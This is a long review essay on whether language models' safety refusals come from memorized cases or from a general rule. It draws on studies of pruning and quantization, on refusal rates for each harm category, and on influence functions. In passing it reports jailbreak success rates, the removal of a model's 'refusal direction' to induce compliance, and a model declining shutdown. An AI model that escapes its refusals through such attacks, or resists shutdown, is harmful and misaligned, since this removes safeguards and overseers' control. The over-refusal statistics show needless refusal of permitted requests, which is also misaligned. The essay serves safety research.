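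The models in this family differ in more than size, though. DeepSeek made the smaller ones by fine-tuning various Qwen and Llama models, and the 70-billion-parameter one started from a model that had already had safety training. Training can make a large difference even between models of the same size. In the same study, QwQ responded safely to 97% of the requests and Sky-T1 to 51%, although both come from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

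A cleaner experiment would give identical safety training to models of several sizes from one family. It still would not isolate memorization, because larger models probably also understand requests better, which would help them apply a rule based on harm.

### Refusal compared with other abilities

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal and five other abilities in the same pruned models. The study used depth pruning, which removes whole blocks of a network instead of single weights. Its four models had 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Two lost 2 of their 16 blocks, one lost 4 of 24, and one lost 7 of 28.

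Refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%, but some other abilities almost disappeared. The next table shows the share of its original score that each ability kept, after subtracting the score expected by chance.

| Ability | Share kept, range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Calling software functions correctly | 0–5% |
| Math word problems | 0–7% |
| Producing structured data | 4–49% |
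| General knowledge | −5–68% |
| Refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones | 29–64% |
| Following instructions | 20–66% |

The safety score averages the share of 100 unsafe prompts that the model refuses and the share of 100 harmless prompts that it helps with. A model that never refuses would score 50%, so Dhoka and colleagues treat 50% as chance. Without correcting for chance, the models would seem to have kept 75–85% of their safety scores.

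In all four models, then, refusal outlasted math and function calling. We can't tell from this comparison how the models stored refusal, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Solving a math problem takes many correct steps in a row, while a model can refuse by getting the first few words right.

Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on a million tokens, a sixth of them from a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The unpruned version of each model supplied the answers. Retraining restored the safety score to 96–104% of its original value, but the math score recovered to only 15–38%. The retraining and test prompts came from different sources, so the models had not simply relearned the test cases.

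General retraining wasn't enough to restore refusal. One pruned Qwen model was retrained without safety data because an automatic planner had assigned the whole budget to other abilities. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 97% before pruning to 50% after retraining, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 51% to 6%. These changes nearly cancelled out in the model's average safety score, which returned almost to its original value.

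### Counting refusals in damaged models

A damaged model may produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a useful answer to a harmful request. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted such outputs separately when they gave 420 harmful inputs to LLaVA 1.6 13B, a model that answers questions about images. The last column of this table shows genuine refusals as a share of all coherent answers.

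| Version | Genuine refusals | Incoherent outputs | Compliance | Refusals among coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| 10% sparsity | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 37.5% |
| 20% sparsity | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36.4% |
| 30% sparsity | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| 50% sparsity | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28.2% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 34.6% |

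Genuine refusals dropped sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity, but about half of the drop came from a rise in incoherent outputs. Among coherent answers, the refusal rate fell fairly steadily. Counting everything except refusals as compliance would have given a compliance rate of 78% at 50% sparsity instead of 56%. If only harmful answers had been counted, the heavily pruned model would have seemed slightly safer than the original.

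Toxicity scores have the same weakness. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* that toxicity fell at high levels of pruning, but they suggest this may only be because the models were writing flatter, less coherent text.

Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". When Jiang and colleagues tested this method on reasoning models, it agreed with human labels only 70% of the time, compared with 88% for a language model trained to spot unsafe content. Dhoka and colleagues' phrase list agreed with human labels on 92% of responses after they fixed a bug that made it miss refusals containing a curly apostrophe, which Llama 3.2 uses. Li and colleagues searched for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" anywhere in a response, so a response that gave full instructions with a warning could still count as a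 refusal.

Compression can also change how models phrase their refusals. Kadadekar found that the versions that lost the most refusals also tended to open their remaining ones in more varied ways. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals became about 68 tokens longer on average. Phrase matching therefore probably misses more refusals after compression. These misses can't explain away the losses, though, because Kadadekar's judge still recorded changes of more than 50 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers, and none of the ten cases changed classification.

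Easy test prompts can make refusal seem sturdier than it is. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity. The share of plain harmful requests it failed to refuse rose only from 1% to 4%. When the requests included strings of characters designed to defeat refusal, the share rose from 1% to 13%.

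The text that guides the pruning matters as well. Chhabra and Khalili used a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by

|W| × ‖X‖

where |W| is the size of the weight and ‖X‖ is the overall strength of the signal that reaches it on a set of sample texts, called calibration data. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. If the calibration data contain no harmful requests, weights that are active mainly on such requests will look unimportant.

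The 13% failure rate came from a version that Chhabra and Khalili had pruned using only harmless instructions as calibration data. When they used harmful requests and refusals instead, the rate was 4%. In Llama 2 7B, the failure rate under the same kind of attack was 9% before pruning, 24% after pruning with harmless calibration data, and 13% after pruning with harmful requests. The harmful calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests, so the benefit may be smaller on other requests.

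Patel and colleagues found a similar benefit with a method that chooses what to remove while the model is running. When a prompt looked harmful, the method kept the channels (groups of weights that share an input) that had been most active on earlier harmful prompts. With 30% of channels removed, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of test prompts with this method and 38% with the ordinary version. Some early loss of refusal therefore results from how developers choose which weights to keep.

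### When compression raises refusal

When a model is compressed, many of its decisions change from compliance to refusal. If refusals are memorized exceptions, compression should mostly cause the opposite change. Li and colleagues report that after 4-bit quantization, Llama 3.2 1B changed its decision on 21 of 100 prompts. It lost 5 refusals, so the other 16 changes must have been new refusals.

Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens safeguards, but their results don't show a general move toward compliance. Of their 24 combinations of model and compression setting, 12 gained more refusals than they lost, 6 lost more than they gained, and 6 gained and lost equal numbers. The individual counts are unreliable because the keyword detector is so crude.

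Kaya found a similar effect with a more careful design. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and the 4-bit quantized version complied with 34.8%. The quantized version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

A second model, Qwen2.5 3B, changed in the opposite direction in a different test. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. According to an AI judge, the share of replies that continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after quantization. Based on human labels, the increase was 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Neither model changed significantly in the other's test, and a third model, Qwen3 4B, did not change significantly in either.

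Kaya then compared the rounding errors of 4-bit quantization with other changes of the same overall size. Shuffled errors and random changes sometimes moved a model's behavior by several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the errors changed the effect almost in proportion.

Reversing the errors reverses their effect on refusal. This is hard to explain as a loss of precisely memorized cases, because changes in either direction should damage those. It looks more like a shift in how readily the model refuses overall. However, the evidence covers only two shifts in small models, and other forms of compression make much larger changes.

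Developers can also prune a model to make it safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that after such pruning, the number of unsafe responses on one benchmark fell from 137, across six categories of harm, to 7, all involving misinformation. But such gains may partly reflect indiscriminate refusal. In Gemma 7B, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 5.7% to 1.0%, while the rate of false refusal rose from 42.5% to 65.0%.

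### What remains inside the models

Chhabra and Khalili pruned or quantized Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in several ways. In every compressed version they examined, they found a refusal direction, which is a single direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and controls refusal. The model complied with many more harmful requests when they removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

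Quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged. Its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. After pruning, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90, and the layer and token position where the direction worked best often changed. In Llama 2, one pruning method shifted them from layer 14 to layer 12 and from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from last.

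Chhabra and Khalili argue that this movement explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones, but their own results make that doubtful. In both models, Wanda moved the direction further when the calibration data included harmful requests, yet those versions resisted attack better. For Llama 3, including harmful requests lowered the similarity to the original direction from 0.90 to 0.73, but it also lowered the failure rate under attack from 13% to 4%. Comparing directions taken from different layers or token positions may also exaggerate how much the mechanism has changed.

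Quantized models can keep the refusal direction and still stop refusing. In Kadadekar's audit, the similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version tested, including those whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 60 points. Kaya found that rounding errors moved activations along the refusal direction, but this also happened in versions whose behavior had not changed.

Models heavily affected by compression still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but they refuse harmful ones less often. That suggests compression damages the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. This fits poorly with the view that refusals are memorized exceptions. If compression deleted stored refusals one by one, a model that had lost most of them should have little left that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in general.

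Chhabra and Khalili could also recover some refusals without retraining, by strengthening the original direction in one layer. The model saw no examples of what to refuse during this repair. The failure rate of their worst pruned model, a version of Llama 2, fell from 60% to about 48% on plain harmful requests. The unpruned model failed on only 16%, so the recovery was far from complete.

Refusal could still depend on memorized exceptions even if its direction survives compression. A model might memorize many separate triggers that all act through one shared direction, and compression could destroy the triggers but leave the direction intact. The method for finding the direction averages over many harmful prompts, so it could miss the loss of triggers for unusual prompts. The direction could also survive if the model had learned a surface rule, as long as harmful prompts tend to share wording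 or topics.

Elluru and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on particular components of their image-and-text model. They ranked the components by how strongly each affected the choice between refusing and complying, and called the top 30 "safety-critical". Pruning those 30 to 50% sparsity left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%. Pruning random sets of 30 components left an average rate of 32.6%, so the "safety-critical" components mattered no more for refusal than randomly chosen ones.

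The random sets probably included some of the safety-critical components, since there were only 81 components in all, and this overlap would make a difference harder to detect. Pruning the other 51 components reduced genuine refusals further, to 27.7%, but also made 12.6% of outputs incoherent. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread across the middle layers and can survive selective damage. Memorized cases could be spread out too, so the result is stronger evidence against a small refusal module than against memorization.

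### A direct test that nobody seems to have run

None of these studies shows which refusals disappear first. Hooker and colleagues' method for image networks could be used to find out. It would compare many compressed and uncompressed versions of a model and identify the prompts that most of one group refuse and most of the other answer. If refusals are memorized exceptions, the ones that turn into compliance should come mainly from kinds of harm that were rare in safety training. No published study appears to have tested this.

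Total refusal rates can't replace such a test, because new refusals can offset lost ones. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies a related technique, which rounds the intermediate values a model keeps while processing text rather than its weights. When these values were rounded to four bits, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with 20.2% of the prompts it had previously refused.

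As with image networks, some decisions will change by chance. Kaya found that even 8-bit quantization changed the judge's label on 3–10% of prompts but did not significantly change the overall rate.

Researchers could start with a model whose safety-training data are public and count the training examples for each kind of harm. They would write the same number of new test prompts for every kind, along with harmless look-alikes. They would then compress the model many times with different calibration data, and make a comparison group of copies with tiny random changes to the weights. After excluding incoherent outputs, they could check whether the refusals lost to compression were more concentrated in the kinds of harm with few training examples than the changes in the comparison group were.

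Researchers would also need to record how firmly the original model refused each prompt. *One Model, Two Precisions*, a 2026 paper on disagreement between quantized copies, cites evidence that quantization reduces confidence most on questions where the original model was already unsure. Kaya cites a 2026 study by Razan and Shivam in which the original model's weakest refusals were the ones that broke. A model can refuse requests for a rare but obvious kind of harm more firmly than ambiguous requests for a common kind.

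If compression removed more refusals for rare kinds of harm than for common ones, even among prompts that the original model had refused equally firmly, that would be the best compression evidence yet for the exception account. If firmness alone predicted the losses, compression would mainly be reversing decisions that were already borderline. Even a clear effect of rarity could be due to redundancy rather than memorization, as Khalid and colleagues proposed for medical images.

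## Are kinds of harm that are rare in training refused less reliably?

Meta's 2023 Llama 2 report attributed the difficulty of safety to a long tail of very specific cases. If models memorize refusals case by case, they should be worst at refusing the kinds of harm that are rarest in their training data. Researchers can test this on ordinary, uncompressed models.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of safety data by training six versions of the model. Each version used the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. A network that predicts human judgments of safety then scored each version's answers to test prompts. As the safety data increased, the average score rose and the worst-scoring answers gradually disappeared.

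Those answers are in the tail of the score distribution, but they don't necessarily involve rare kinds of harm. A common kind of request with unusually clever wording could also produce a very bad answer. The experiment added data on every kind of harm at once, so it can't separate the effect of data on rare kinds from that of data on common ones.

The same report contains evidence for a general rule. Early versions of Llama 2's chat model quickly learned from written examples to explain why a topic was sensitive, often in more detail than the average annotator. Meta therefore stopped collecting such examples after a few thousand and switched to preference training. A model that had only memorized these examples couldn't have handled new prompts this well, unless they closely resembled the training prompts.

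### How quickly the gains level off

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used much less safety data. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones, mostly paired with refusals. Without the added examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 hand-checked malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. With 2,000, the model was also overcautious on more than half of a set of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

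In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B with smaller steps. They drew the safety examples either at random or in equal numbers from each category of harm. The harmfulness score in the table runs from 0 to 4, and was 2.37 without safety examples. Attack success is the share of prompts with added jailbreaks that led to an unsafe response.

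| Safety examples | Harmfulness, random | Harmfulness, balanced | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 50.7% | 49.5% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.4% |

With random sampling, the first 500 examples reduced harmfulness about 96% as much as 1,000 did. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that about 1,000 examples were enough for models that reason at length before answering.

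The fact that harmfulness levels off so quickly suggests that the model learned a rule. If every kind of harm needed its own examples, harmfulness should keep falling as the data covered more of the rare kinds. In Meta's experiment, the tail of bad answers shrank slowly, which is closer to what we'd expect if the model were memorizing exceptions.

A model's average score can level off while its worst answers keep disappearing. Suppose that 500 examples teach the model a rule that covers 95% of harmful test prompts, and the other 5% belong to hundreds of rare kinds that each need their own example. After the first 500 examples, the average can improve by at most 5 points, so it will look almost flat. The worst answers will still disappear, one kind at a time, as training adds examples of the rare kinds.

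The two experiments seem to fit this explanation. For Bianchi and colleagues, the gains leveled off at roughly 1,000 safety samples, which is about the smallest amount Meta added, and Llama 2 kept improving well beyond that. But 1,000 samples made up only about 0.1% of Meta's training mix, compared with 5% in the smaller experiment, and Meta's annotators wrote their prompts to provoke bad answers. A rule could also produce a slowly shrinking tail on its own, if extra data helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless requests more precisely.

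The balanced samples are a weak test of whether rare kinds of harm need their own examples. A random sample of 150 may contain very few examples of a rare kind, so balancing should help most when the sample is small. At 150 examples, balancing lowered attack success by 4 points, and at 500 it made almost no difference. But the gap was bound to shrink, because both methods drew from the same 2,483 examples and larger samples overlap more. The improvement on the rarest kinds could also be larger than the average.

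### Results for each category of harm

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared categories of harm directly in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose built-in safeguards other developers had removed, and trained each on about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They tested the models on three benchmarks whose prompts differed markedly from the training prompts. GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts into categories and judged the responses.

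They compared standard DPO, which presents the pairs in random order, with a method that presents them in three stages, from easy to hard. A pair is easy if the model's answer before training is closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model, and DPO limits how far the next stage can move away from it.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, standard DPO | Harmful responses, staged |
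|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
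| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **All categories under 5%** | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| **All categories of 5% or more** | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Under standard DPO, prompts from rare categories were 1.8 times as likely to draw a harmful response as prompts from common ones. Staged training cut both rates by about three quarters, so the ratio fell only to 1.7. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that staged training helped most where training data were scarcest, which is true when the improvement is measured in percentage points.

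But the ratio is stable only because the common categories include "other or not clearly harmful", whose prompts drew the most harmful responses under both methods. If we leave that category out and weight the other common categories by their share of the test prompts, the common rate falls from 13.8% under standard DPO to 2.3% under staged training, and the ratio rises from 2.1 to 3.3. Staged training made refusal more reliable in almost every category, but harmful responses fell by a larger proportion in the clearly harmful common categories than in the rare ones.

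After staged training, the rate for rare categories fell to 7.5% without any additional examples. This was less than half the rate for common categories under standard DPO. A category's frequency therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how well a model can learn to refuse it.

### Is rarity the cause?

Frequency in the training data explains some rows of the table poorly. Illegal activity and hate had almost equal shares of the data, but under standard DPO, prompts about illegal activity drew three times as many harmful responses as prompts about hate. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category and drew no harmful responses, although the benchmarks contained only about 20 such prompts.

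Models may refuse less reliably in some rare categories because people disagree about whether they should refuse. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models on 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. On average, the models complied with about a tenth of requests involving child-related crimes. Most of them readily gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for it. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics, which earlier GPT models had usually rejected, and OpenAI's published policy permitted such answers. Such differences probably reflect what developers wanted.

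In the study by Kumar and colleagues, some kinds of harm may even have been rare because they were ambiguous. The researchers began with 92,840 pairs and kept only those in which GPT-4o-mini classified the preferred response as safe and the other as unsafe. Its instructions covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. A misleading campaign speech or bad tax advice doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so the filter probably discarded many such pairs.

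Ambiguity of this kind can't explain the whole gap. Without political campaigning and professional advice, models trained with standard DPO still gave harmful responses in the remaining rare categories 26.7% of the time, about twice the 13.8% for the clearly harmful common categories. Fraud best supports the frequency explanation because few people would defend helping with it. But fraud is usually illegal, and the models had trained on many prompts about illegal activity, so its 2.5% share may understate how much relevant training they received.

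The judge's accuracy could also have differed between kinds of harm. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful responses that it labeled safe. Kumar and colleagues balanced that sample across models and benchmarks, but not across kinds of harm. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) found that another automated judge agreed with people more often about weapons and cybercrime than about misinformation.

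The models' earlier training is a more serious problem. Before DPO, they still responded safely to between 6% and 27% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Their perfect record on child sexual abuse may be left over from their original safety training. DPO may also have restored old refusals in other categories, in which case the frequencies in the DPO data would be the wrong measure of how rare each kind of harm was in training.

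*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited finished models from several developers and found that they intervened less consistently against language targeting disabled people than against other kinds of abuse. It suggests that safety datasets contain too few examples of such language, but acknowledges that the models' behavior alone can't confirm this.

The number of training examples may matter less than what the model learns from them. Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment with about four times as many training pairs from a noisier dataset. After standard DPO on this larger dataset, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 72% of benchmark prompts, compared with 22% after training on the smaller, cleaner one.

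Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, studied which safety examples help most when developers mix them into later fine-tuning. They divided harmful prompts into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely, then paired them all with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models they tested, training on the prompts that the model had answered unsafely made it more resistant to harmful requests from other benchmarks. Training on prompts that a model fails to refuse therefore helps, but those prompts need not come from categories with few training examples.

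### Changing the mix of harms

A controlled experiment would vary the number of training examples about one kind of harm while keeping the total amount of safety data the same. For example, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model on 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 examples about fraud and fill the rest of the safety data with examples of other harms. They would test every copy with the same prompts and the same judge, and include harmless questions about money to check whether a copy had merely become more likely to refuse anything financial. They would then repeat the experiment with other categories, in case fraud is unusually difficult or ambiguous.

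If refusal follows a general rule, a model trained on ten examples of refusing fraud, or even none, might refuse fraud almost as reliably as one trained on 1,000. Developers have little reason to leave a kind of harm out of their own products' training or include only a few examples of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes safety training that covers every category of harm in the developer's policy.

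No published study appears to have tested this directly, but two come close. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on harmful requests from one, two, four or six topics, then tested them on other topics. The total number of examples affected safety more than the number of topics did. Most models improved mainly within the first 2,000 examples, although Qwen2.5 7B kept improving steadily. However, all the models had already received safety training, which may have covered the test topics.

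Their results also suggest that the rare cases may involve unusual ways of asking more than unusual subjects. Attack success rates varied only a little between topics but considerably between jailbreak styles. Meta's annotators had varied both topic and style, so the specific cases that worried Touvron and colleagues may have been rare because of their style.

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying one kind of harm at a time. They distinguished prompts with explicitly harmful content but no malicious intent, such as those containing slurs or banned terms, from prompts with malicious intent but no explicit content, such as veiled insults. They held the number of malicious-intent examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and raised the number of explicit-content examples from 0 to 100,000.

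At first, the added examples improved safety on both malicious-intent and explicit-content prompts, which suggests that the model was learning something common to both. Safety then leveled off on malicious-intent prompts but kept improving on explicit-content prompts. A general rule explains the early gains, but not why explicit-content prompts continued to need more data.

Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to missing knowledge. They give the example of acetaminophen, a painkiller, and "acetomorphine", a similar-looking name for heroin. A model might have a good rule against helping people obtain illegal drugs and still break it because it doesn't recognize "acetomorphine" as heroin.

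To supply the missing knowledge, they let a trained model look up information and had it review its own answers. Its rate of safe responses rose from 72.9% to 90.1% on explicit-content prompts, but only from 88.4% to 91.3% on prompts that combined explicit content with malicious intent. The self-review may have produced some of the improvement, and both groups of prompts are much broader than a single kind of harm such as fraud. Still, the result suggests that part of the long tail consists of facts a model needs to apply its rule. Compression tends to damage factual recall early, so a compressed model could keep a general refusal rule and still fail on harmful requests that take obscure knowledge to recognize.

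## Can a refusal be traced to particular training examples?

Researchers use influence functions to estimate which training examples a given refusal depends on. Counting the training examples for each kind of harm can show how well a model handles fraud or hate speech on average, but it can't identify those examples.

### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Retraining the model with each example reweighted would measure this directly, but a dataset of 64,000 examples would require 64,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought into deep learning from statistics in 2017, need only one trained model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled the method to language models with 52 billion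 parameters.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimize J(θ), the average loss over N examples. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, training instead minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on z. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the best weights move:

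dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of J for every pair of weights. Multiplying by its inverse means that the weights move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and only a little where it curves sharply. The last step translates the movement of the weights into a change in some behavior f, such as the log-probability of a refusal:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

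If the influence is positive, giving z more weight makes the refusal more likely. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. Suppose a model had a single parameter, with a curvature of 2, a gradient of −0.5 for z and a gradient of 3 for the refusal. The influence would be −3 × ½ × (−0.5) = 0.75. With 1,000 training examples, removing z should lower the log-probability of refusing by 0.00075.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The usual approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables, which summarize the signals entering the layer and the error signals that come back to it during training.

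Even without the approximation, the formula can be misleading because it assumes that training reached a single lowest point. Developers usually stop before that, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. Researchers therefore add a correction that keeps the calculation stable. As Grosse and colleagues explain, this correction changes what the formula estimates. The corrected formula estimates how the model would change if it trained slightly more on z while staying close to its current weights and outputs. It can't capture larger changes in how a model works, and it doesn't predict what would happen if a whole group of similar examples were removed at once.

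### One near-copy or a thousand small contributions

Suppose a model's safety training included 1,000 refusals, and it now declines a new request to forge concert tickets 95% of the time. Its log-odds of refusing (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of complying) are about 3. If the log-odds would have been −2 without any of the 1,000 refusals, then those refusals contributed 5 in total.

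In the first version of the story, one training example was a nearly identical request about festival tickets. It contributed 4, and the other 999 contributed 1 between them. In the second version, all 1,000 contributed 0.005 each. If contributions simply add up, removing examples and retraining would give these refusal rates:

| Examples removed | One near-copy dominates | Influence is spread evenly |
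|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| The most influential one | 27% | 95% |
| The most influential 100 | 25% | 92% |
| 100 at random | 95%, if the near-copy remains | 92% |

The exception account predicts the first pattern. The two rule-based accounts predict something closer to the second, where refusal would fall to 27% only after 800 examples were removed. The influential examples would share words such as "ticket" if the rule were about wording, but could involve quite different kinds of fraud if the rule were about harm.

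Removing a single training example can have little effect if near-copies of it remain. It is more informative to remove the examples the method identifies as influential and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. If influence is concentrated in a few examples and the method has found them, removing them should weaken the refusal much more than random removal does.

### Influence in large language models

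Grosse and colleagues looked for pretraining passages that made particular responses more likely. They tested four models, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and usually searched at least 10 million passages. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a passage to the training data multiplied the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. For the eight responses they plotted from the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1.

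The influence was still very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the response. But 1% of several million passages is tens of thousands, so these responses didn't come from a handful of memorized texts.

In one of the responses, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down, which is a kind of refusal. In the smallest model, the most influential passages merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. In the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, doesn't want its crew to leave. The pattern resembles a surface rule in the small model but a concept in the large one. Grosse and colleagues analyzed only pretrained models, so their results concern where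 such a response might first come from, not how safety training teaches a model to refuse.

In the later paper *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data with every sentence that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern removed. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. A training example could likewise score highly for a refusal because it shares the refusal's polite tone or a stock phrase.

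Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which models learned a general rule even after examples of it were removed. Misra and Mahowald deleted phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data, but models trained on the rest still learned the construction because they could infer it from related ones.

### Deleting and rewriting refusals

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to rank training examples, then changed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones and retrained the models. For each model, they changed 1,600 of the 64,000 fine-tuning examples, or 2.5%. They deleted those examples, counted them twice, or kept the prompts and replaced the answers with stock refusals or stock expressions of compliance. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

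The main experiments concerned abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Across four models, deleting influential examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting examples as abstentions worked much better. It raised OLMo2-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 46.9% to 50.2% when the examples were chosen at random, and to 59.7% when they were the ones predicted to encourage abstention most.

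Rewriting the examples at the opposite end of the ranking raised abstention even more, to 63.3%. Many of these examples had taught the model to answer when it should have abstained. In one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the training answer is a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows average scores, out of 100, across five sets of harmful prompts, where higher is safer. "Most influential" means the 1,600 examples predicted to strengthen refusal most.

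| Change to 1,600 examples | Most influential | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Deleted | 79.2 | 77.2 |
| Counted twice | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9 | 79.7 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 45.5 | 54.9 |

Deleting the 1,600 most influential examples lowered the safety score slightly less than deleting random ones. If refusal in general had depended on those examples, the score should have fallen sharply.

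Rewriting an example teaches the model something new as well as removing the original, so a large effect from rewriting doesn't show that the original was indispensable. Even rewriting 1,600 random examples as compliance lowered the score by about 26 points, and choosing influential ones lowered it by only another 9. Still, the influence ranking did find prompts that matter for refusal, because rewriting the influential examples as refusals raised the score by about 4 points, while rewriting random ones didn't raise it.

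That gain probably had a downside, since the model's score on XSTest, a benchmark for false refusals, fell from 51.6 to 25.2. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as a rise in false refusals. This is plausible but incomplete, because the score also fell to exactly 25.2 when they rewrote the responses in the same examples to comply. XSTest includes unsafe prompts as well, and a model would lose points for complying with those.

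Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* appears consistent with the deletion result, since refusal was the only one of the seven behaviors they tested that they judged removable. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents, then tried to remove each behavior by deleting the 10% or 25% of documents most associated with it. For most of the behaviors, such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid, this worked no better than deleting documents at random.

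They also trained a model only on coding problems. It picked up most of the other behaviors to some degree, but its refusal rate didn't rise. When they added the roughly 6,000 documents most associated with refusal, its refusal rate rose. So the model needed examples of refusal, and didn't learn it simply by learning to act as an assistant.

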